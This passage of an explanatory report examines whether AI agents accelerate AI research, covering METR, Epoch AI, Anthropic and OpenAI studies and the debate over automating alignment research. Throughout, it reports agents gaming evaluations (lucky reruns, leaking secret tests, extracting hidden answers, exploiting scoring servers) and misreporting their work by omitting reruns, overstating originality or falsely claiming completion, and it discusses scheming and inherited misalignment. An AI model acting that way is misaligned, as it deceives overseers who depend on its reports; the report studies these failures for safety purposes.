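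METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said it would be painful to be assigned to work without AI on a job that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours alone. Tasks like that would have shown a large speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

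Timing tasks also became difficult, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long the first task took. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its estimates are likely too low, but it can't say by how much. Randomly withholding AI from individual tasks doesn't work well once people depend on it, and OpenAI's researchers, who run four or more agents at once, would be even harder to study this way.

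Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI had changed their work. It asked separately about speed and value, which can differ. For example, someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

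The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast. The medians for value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 depending on how METR worded the question. The estimates from OpenAI's staff survey, 1.4 and 1.7, fall in the same range. Anthropic's poll, which had a median of four, asked about output, but respondents may have thought mostly about speed.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents thought that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down developers in METR's first trial. The two groups did different kinds of work, so these results don't directly contradict each other. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined the seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could find public work by only two, and concluded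 that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may well have been unusually keen on AI.

### From more code to finished software

Company records don't depend on self-assessment, but they can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer then double, and the share that the firm later reverts doesn't rise.

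Such a result would count against the idea that more AI-written code means more broken code. But a developer told to double output can split one change into two, and a firm reverts a change only after someone notices it causes problems. Code that works but is clumsy or unnecessary would usually stay. The firm would know that it could merge twice as many changes without an obvious loss of quality, but not whether it had produced twice as much useful software.

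The number of releases is a closer measure of what users receive. If the developers did three times as much coding and published 1.5 times as many releases, the average release would take twice as much coding as before. The extra code might add or improve features, or much of it might add little. The firm would need data such as sales or downloads to find out which.

Extra code could be more or less valuable to AI companies than to ordinary software firms. Much of AI companies' code runs an experiment once and never reaches a customer, so counting software releases would miss its benefits. But experiments compete for computing power, and ten times as many ideas are of limited use to a company that has enough computing power to test only twice as many.

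OpenAI measures the capability of its finished models with an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17 percent higher. Since August 2025, agents have also gone from a minor part of OpenAI's research to running for several times as many hours as its staff work.

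The two rates come from different sets of benchmarks, and OpenAI's models score higher on its own version. The comparison may also be too early. Agents began working more hours than people only in June 2026, and a model takes months to build, so most of the research that agents helped with this autumn has probably not been used in a finished model yet.

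## Epoch AI's test: can agents invent a training method?

People at OpenAI and Anthropic choose the problems their agents work on and often supply the ideas, so the companies' figures can't show how far an agent would get alone. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, published in October 2026, tests this more directly. Owen and Bye explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that the researchers asked two models to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen.

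### The human method

The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). It addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning on maths and code, where each attempt gets a single score. If a 200-token program crashes, the model learns that the program failed but not which tokens caused the failure. The error message often contains that information, but ordinary training doesn't use it.

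SDPO uses the message by making the model its own teacher. The model first writes an answer y to a question x. The same model then reads the feedback f as well, and works out how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer if it had known. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions towards these better-informed ones. Roughly, the signal for each token yₜ is

log π(yₜ | x, f, earlier tokens) − log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

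where π is the probability that the model gives the token. Suppose the model wrote a wrong loop limit with probability 0.6, and after reading the error message would give it only 0.05. The signal is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training makes that token less likely. A correct line elsewhere in the program keeps about the same probability and gets a signal near zero. The method needs no larger model to act as teacher and no separate reward model.

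### What the agents produced

Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each find a new technique for post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight graphics processors for about 16 days, and no internet access. Each had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. Epoch AI then expressed each agent's improvement over the baseline as a share of SDPO's improvement.

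On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its technique made training much slower, and a company could have used that extra time to train with another method. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's work that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15 percent. Sol seems to have copied even this part from earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

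Both agents reported better results than these. When they failed to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs, which gives an ineffective method more chances to score well by luck. Suppose a method has no effect and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. If SDPO's real gain were five points, that best run would appear to achieve about 30 percent of it.

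The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure), but they can't tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

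The agents also overstated how original their work was. They described their own mechanisms at length, although these had very little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier methods that their reasoning showed they had used. Few of their statements were false, so a reviewer checking the write-ups line by line could have approved them. The researchers had to go back to the experiments to find out what the agents had left out.

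### Models that already knew the answer

Two newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but never mentioned the method in its account of the work, so Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but neither it nor the two newer models matched the original result.

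Having the idea is therefore only part of the difficulty. Epoch AI's agents had to turn a description into a working method, and to keep going when the first attempts failed for reasons that might have had nothing to do with the idea. Anthropic reports that models went from about 20 percent to near-perfect scores in fifteen months on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, but that test supplies the original code and data.

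The comparison with SDPO is rather harsh on the agents, because SDPO is a published success and people presumably tried many other ideas that year that failed. A competent human team starting from scratch with 3,000 GPU-hours might well fall short of it too. The study also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. The low scores are still decent evidence that these agents could not reliably invent good training methods in mid-2026. The difficulty of the task is less of an excuse for the inflated reports, since an agent could have honestly reported that nothing worked.

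### Two rejected papers

Much research has no baseline to beat, so someone has to decide what evidence would settle a question and when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do such research, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper concerned personas and the other TabPFN, a model for data in tables. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credits for GPUs and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

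The researchers chose this method because ordinary peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
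|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help, including setting up the machines and running hundreds of experiments. They also understood the questions, and the directions they first proposed closely resembled the human authors'. They went wrong when they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, got negative results, and presented those results as findings.

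A small test can miss a real effect. Suppose a technique raises a success rate from 50 to 60 percent. A standard significance test would miss the improvement about nine times in ten with 20 examples in each group, and about one time in ten with 500. The agents could have afforded larger tests. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235, and that one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline. Both had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of the six days.

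Feedback didn't help much. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and keeping the same design, when the experiments needed replacing. One of the outside review tools was more lenient, and according to R&D World the agents gave it too much weight and cited it in their final reports. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, found the prose so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. Epoch AI's agents had the opposite problem and made weak results sound strong.

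Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the software around Opus had caused the failures, and saw nearly all of them again. The findings are still open to doubt because the two reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the question in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, as it acknowledges in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The co-authors disagree about why the agents failed; some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they settled on an early view and couldn't use feedback.

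Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are so low that even considerable bias wouldn't change the verdict. The small sample is a bigger weakness, because two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research.

### Tasks with a fixed score

Agents do much better when someone else has set the goal and a program can measure progress towards it. Anthropic's speed test on training code, where Claude reached its 52-fold gain, is one such task. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. It doesn't have to decide whether faster code is worth having, and a bad idea wastes only one short run. AI as Normal Technology predicts that quick progress will continue where success is this easy to check, particularly in making existing systems more efficient, but expresses doubt that this will lead to broad self-improvement.

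Results are more mixed in public speed contests, where contestants try to train a small model to a set standard in the least time. Kirgis and colleagues cite an automated search by the company Prime Intellect that beat the human baseline in one such contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. METR studied a public speed contest in 2026 and found little progress from agents and several attempts to game the score. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. When Prime Intellect ran newer agents without internet access, the models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method.

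An agent can also raise a fixed score by cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before its release and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's ability therefore depended heavily on how it counted these attempts. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes similar behaviour in a contest to train an image classifier, where Fable 5 led in both speed and exploiting the rules.

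*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gives some idea of how common this is. The paper examines 252 solutions by agents to AI development tasks, each the best of a model's three attempts at a task. Only three solutions (1.2 percent) contained a new approach, while 16 (6.3 percent) exploited a shortcut in the evaluation. GPT-5.5 produced eight of those 16.

Most of the other solutions combined established techniques, which can still produce large gains. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a single agent improved a network by almost 27 percentage points over a long series of experiments. The largest gain came from its first accepted idea, which was to add a feedforward layer, a standard component of modern networks. Later gains came mostly from adjusting the training settings and borrowing from published papers. The study compares the agent to a well-read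 research assistant. Such an assistant is valuable to a company that progresses mainly through many small improvements, as Anthropic argues it does.

### Training a model to propose better experiments

If agents are poor judges of what to try, developers may be able to train them to judge better. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with the open model Qwen3.8-27B in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Qwen proposes a change to how a small language model is trained, GPT-6 Astra writes the code, and a training run from scratch tests whether the small model improves.

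Ordinary reinforcement learning would be far too expensive. It might need 25,600 proposals, and at 45 GPU-hours per training run, testing them would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. Lin and colleagues instead had GPT-6 Sol predict the result of each proposal from records of real experiments, and used its predictions as the reward. They started with 100 real runs. Three times during training, they ran the proposals that Sol rated highly and added the results to the records, for a total of 200 real runs.

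They then tested the proposals with real training runs on ten tasks that they had kept out of training. The table covers the models that write text one token at a time. It gives the average gain in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Source of the proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | −7.9 | 70% |
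| Qwen, shown 300 experiments | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 experiments | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen after training | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained Qwen made the largest average gain by a wide margin, but the gain was small in absolute terms: 0.017 bits per byte, or about 2 percent if the original model needs 0.9. Qwen also beat the better-informed Sol in only 52 percent of the 60 test situations, so its lead must come from a few large wins. In a separate trial, Lin and colleagues left the Qwen3 family of models out of training, and the trained Qwen's average gain on those models was more than twice Sol's. Collecting the data cost $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 for the 300 experiments, but reinforcement learning raised the total to $56,100, a saving of only $3,900.

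The predictions got worse when Lin and colleagues stopped correcting them. With only the original 100 records, Sol at first picked the better of two proposals 72 percent of the time. By the end of a longer training run, this had fallen to 37 percent, worse than chance, because Qwen had learned to make the kind of proposals that Sol overrated. One was a change to the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights) for a small model called NanoChat. Sol predicted a clear improvement, but the change did real harm. Without correction, this change rose from 30 to 79 percent of the proposals for NanoChat. Once the true result was in the records, it fell to 8 percent.

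The experiment is still some way from recursive self-improvement. Qwen learned to improve smaller models, and nobody used its proposals to build a better Qwen. Qwen also only proposed changes, while stronger models wrote the code and predicted the results. Lin and colleagues list longer research projects and post-training as future work.

### False reports and the next model

The NanoChat case involved an honest mistake in prediction, but a false report from an agent could do the same damage. Later agents decide what to try by reading the records of earlier experiments, so an invented gain would lead to more experiments and might end up in the next model's training recipe.

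Companies already use agents in this position. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol carried out part of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI estimated that this saved several weeks of researchers' time, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that Sol's role doesn't appear in the 81-page system card. Sol left its reruns out of its report in Epoch AI's test, so a company can't assume that it would report its work more fully on the job, although there is no evidence that it misreported anything about Luna.

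Inflated reports matter less if someone repeats the experiments. Suppose agents test 100 ideas, of which ten really help. They report success for those ten and, because of lucky reruns, for 30 of the useless ones, so three quarters of the reported successes are false. If the company repeats all 40 experiments once, under conditions that a useless idea passes only 5 percent of the time, one or two false successes remain beside the ten real ones. That improvement is worth 40 training runs, and the repeats take very little of anyone's time.

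Repeating the experiment doesn't catch an agent that has exploited the scoring, because the same loophole will produce the same high score again. Someone has to read the code or test the result in a way the agent couldn't anticipate. Open-ended work takes even more effort to check. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who had spent months on the same question, and each review took days. Agents are thus most useful where a program can measure the result, which is also where a company can most easily check their claims. There is much less reason to trust their reports in areas such as alignment, where researchers often don't have a reliable score.

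## Claude agents given an alignment research problem

Alignment research aims to make models behave as their developers intend, and little of it can be scored by a program. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an alignment problem that can be scored this way. The agents far outperformed the human baseline, and the result is now part of an older dispute about whether developers should hand alignment research over to AI.

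### A weak teacher and a strong student

If models become much more capable than people, their developers will have to train them with feedback that is often wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model stands in for people and labels a set of examples. A stronger model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones, and the researchers measure how much better it performs than the weak model.

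In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two other tasks were to judge whether a maths solution was correct and whether a piece of code was correct.

The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

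(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the teacher's accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that reaches 64.6 percent has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4 percent has recovered 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

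### Five days of work by nine agents

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a shared forum, a shared code store and a server that scored its predictions (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and decided what to try next. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

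The comparison favored the agents. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The agents also had more time: two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. Still, the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is too large for the extra hours alone to explain, and a company can buy more agent-hours much more easily than it can hire alignment researchers.

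People also influenced the search more than the headline result suggests. They chose the problem and how it was scored, and they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. Imposing a detailed workflow also hurt progress, as agents that had to follow fixed steps rushed into full experiments instead of running a small test first, as they did when left to themselves.

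One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, shows what kind of idea they came up with. It compares the teacher's label with the strong model's own leaning before training. Suppose the strong model gives answer B an 80 percent chance of being the better one, but the teacher, which is right 70 percent of the time, picks A. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37

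so the corrected label leans towards B. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example, trains the student on the corrected labels, and then repeats the correction using the student's improved judgement.

This works well when the strong model is more accurate than its teacher and its leanings are honest. If the strong model were misaligned and the teacher were a person, the same method could overrule the person in exactly the cases where the person was right to object. A high score therefore shows that the agents found a good way to elicit a model's knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that they found a safe way to supervise a model that may be misaligned.

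### Cheating and transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the maths task, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and had the student choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. In the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one with the highest score, and some used the scoring server's responses to work out a few of the correct labels.

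Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Some of the shortcuts in maths and coding also worked on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside to catch methods that don't generalise.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions meant the agents' methods were selected partly on the test data, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. Scores on tasks not used in the search are a better guide. The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to maths and coding, adjusting only the settings. The better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding, where it relied on the strong model's poor initial guesses.

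The team applied one of the agents' methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's initial leanings on that data were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect that they didn't draw those leanings out well enough. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78. They tested no other method at production scale, so we don't know how the one that scored 0.97 would have done.

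A follow-up study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog had more encouraging results on transfer. Agents developed fine-tuning and reinforcement learning methods to reduce common faults such as deception and sycophancy. Their best method improved safety benchmarks without lowering capability, outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. It also held up in an audit that used long conversations, which is a harder test than a benchmark of single questions. However, the agents again worked towards measurable scores, which much of alignment research doesn't have.

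### Why delegate alignment research

The main argument for delegating alignment research to agents is that they are already speeding up capability research. If agents made capability research five times faster but didn't speed up alignment research, capabilities would advance by what used to be ten years of progress in the two years it took people to solve a safety problem. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up the development of more capable AI and another in which it speeds up the work of making AI safe. Carlsmith thinks the second loop has to outpace or restrain the first.

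OpenAI gives a similar reason for building an automated researcher, which is that the system could also work on alignment. But it says it can't assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities, and according to Fortune (2026), many AI safety experts share that doubt. Agents speed up both safety and capabilities research, so a company would have to direct enough agents and computing power to safety for it to keep pace.

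Wen and colleagues' second argument is that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Giving agents the well-defined problems would free people to work on the vaguer ones. The researchers also needed much less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that developers should first build AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, then use its help to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith argues that building such an AI can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, because people who could do the latter without help could also build the automated researchers. People may be able to build these researchers even if they could never align a superintelligence on their own.

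How much agents can contribute to alignment research depends on whether people can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about ideas that experiments can test, because the sciences have a good record of settling such questions. He is much less optimistic about work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, such as an overall safety strategy or a theory of how future models might fail. Philosophers have argued this way for centuries without settling many of their disagreements.

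He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. If a technique lets people judge work beyond their expertise in such tests, there is some reason to trust it on alignment research that nobody can check directly.

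### Safety assessments that are hard to check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automating alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to make it fail. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess whether the next is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden aim. The assessment combines the results of many experiments into one estimate of the risk, which developers use to decide whether to release the model.

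Developers have to check the estimate using indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, because they can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. They then have to judge how well that evidence applies to the real case. In physics, later experiments exposed mistakes such as the belief that light travels through an invisible "aether", but a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

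This applies less to current models. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and corrected the goblin habit after release, so developers can learn from mistakes while the harm is limited. Bowkis and colleagues accept that alignment methods can be tested on weaker models, but they doubt that methods that succeed on those models will also work on models that surpass people.

They also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones judges tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current agents also aren't especially honest about failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in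 which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

Shared errors are perhaps the most serious problem, because they can ruin an assessment even if most of the papers are sound. Suppose developers initially think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and agents then write ten papers. Each reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1 percent.

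Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. There is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the risk is still 50 percent. The overall risk is then

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%

or about fifty times the first estimate. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share weights and training, and they can produce a hundred papers before anyone questions the theory.

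Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will help with this kind of work. If a strong model can learn well from flawed supervision, people could train agents to judge research that people themselves judge poorly. But calculating the share of the gap recovered requires knowing the ceiling, which requires correct labels. Researchers have those for chat preferences and maths problems, but nobody has a reliable set for whether a safety assessment is sound. Developers would have to trust that a method that worked on chat preferences and maths problems also works on safety assessments.

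### Critics who reject the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that developers shouldn't give alignment research to AI at all. They opposed an early version of the plan at OpenAI, which their colleague Rob Bensinger summed up in a forum post as "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a human-level AI could not solve alignment. They say an AI able to solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such a system before alignment was solved. By early 2024, they preferred enhancing human intelligence and leaving alignment to the enhanced people.

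Connor Leahy and colleagues made a related objection in 2024. They argued that the plan gets the order wrong because using AI safely requires alignment, so somebody has to do the aligning at some point, and no one explains when.

Carlsmith replies that safety doesn't depend only on a model's aims. For a period, models may be capable enough to help a great deal with alignment but, given good security and monitoring, not capable enough to overpower people. He admits that this period may be very short or may never come. The weak-to-strong experiment gives his argument limited support, since the agents did useful research and people caught their cheating. But the researchers were watching a small, contained task with known answers, and those conditions are about as favourable for oversight as they can be.

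The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares depends on how hard alignment is. If the best human researchers could solve it given enough time, thousands of AI researchers at that level, working much faster, could probably solve it too. If it is beyond human ability, more work at that level won't be enough. Neither side has strong evidence about how hard alignment is. Carlsmith argues against giving up on AI's help before seriously trying to use it, because it is the most powerful tool available. He also thinks failed attempts could produce evidence of danger and so strengthen the case for slowing down.

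In a LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter argues that when an agent reports that a theory is missing something, a person can usually check the missing piece, but can't confirm a report that the theory looks complete. Carlsmith answers that developers face the same difficulty when they ask a model for a better network design, so they have commercial reasons to solve it. This is a fair answer for agents that are trying to help, but a missed flaw in a safety argument could be catastrophic, while a missed network design only makes a company somewhat less efficient.

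Another commenter suggests that capability research may be easier to automate, because sales eventually show whether a model is useful and developers can recover from failed attempts. Carlsmith agrees that this is quite possible, so he supports norms and laws to hold back capability research even if alignment research can be automated. He also worries that developers may use the promise of automated safety as an excuse to press ahead.

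### Inherited misalignment

The arguments so far concern agents that make mistakes or cheat for a better score. A misaligned agent that helps to build the next model could also pass on its misalignment. This could happen by accident, as in subliminal learning, if the agent writes training data for a model with the same base. An agent with aims of its own could also do it deliberately, by doing poor safety work or withholding its best ideas. Reviewers can find poor work by checking it, but they would find it much harder to notice that an agent had withheld good work.

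In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat in training also did dishonest work on safety code. Wen and colleagues report nothing like this from their agents, whose cheating only raised their scores. The earlier finding is still a reason to take such cheating seriously, because a model that learns to cheat on ordinary tasks may also cheat on safety work.

Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in current models could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors. Even a small risk per generation would accumulate. If each new model has a 2 percent chance of becoming misaligned without anyone noticing, and a misaligned model always passes the fault on, the chance that the tenth is misaligned is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. The actual chance could be lower, because a fault might fade with fresh training or a later check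 might catch it. It could also be higher, because the risk per generation might rise as the agents take over more of the checking.

In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that models were scheming. He thought the first good automated researchers might resemble those models and might need to do only short, limited tasks with no long-term aims. The point about short tasks is now weaker, because OpenAI's agents take on some tasks that would occupy a skilled researcher for days. If agents turned out to be scheming, Carlsmith would first look for another plan. Failing that, he would consider using them, but only temporarily, under strict controls and for work that people can check thoroughly.

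Bowkis and colleagues propose follow-up studies, including one that would measure how well people can check research. One team would have an agent plant errors in research papers, and a second team, with AI help, would try to find them. If the second team found 60 out of 100, developers would know that their review misses many errors. They could also use the test to compare ways of reviewing. Errors that agents make unprompted may be harder to find than planted ones, so even a perfect result would leave some doubt about the review.

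## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the feedback argument

The case for giving alignment research to agents assumes that agents are already speeding up capability research. The best outside evidence for that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is now the main reason. If faster research produces better AI, and better AI speeds up research, the pace could keep rising by itself. METR's assessment doesn't settle whether it will, but it provides estimates relevant to this argument, which Good made long before.

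### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied data that outsiders rarely see, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on agents. Anthropic turned down a few of their requests. METR took no money, only free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

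In exchange for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

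Anthropic told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for speeding up too. The safety reason is fair, since sharing that information would spread the risk METR was studying. But the commercial reason would lead to much the same redactions, and a reader can't tell which reason was behind any particular redaction.

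Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have provided some evidence on whether safety research is keeping up.

### How the index measures pace

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index places models and benchmarks on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. It assumes, roughly, that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

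score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1. A model at 150 on the index gets half the questions right, one at 160 gets 73 percent, one at 170 gets 88 percent and one at 180 gets 95 percent. Each model is ten points above the one before, but the gain in score shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7. At 95 percent, a change of one percentage point in the score is worth about two points on the index, so a few badly written questions can distort the estimate of a model's ability. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

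The pace of progress is the number of index points that new models gain per year. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate also depends on which models METR includes when it compares the two trends, and on where it ends the old one. Across alternative choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR allows for this in its overall judgement and would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

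When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR leaves open two explanations. The first is that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low. For example, a current gain of 19 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 10 points, but only 1.4 times a pace of 13.6. The second is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's trend may be the better guide to real capability.

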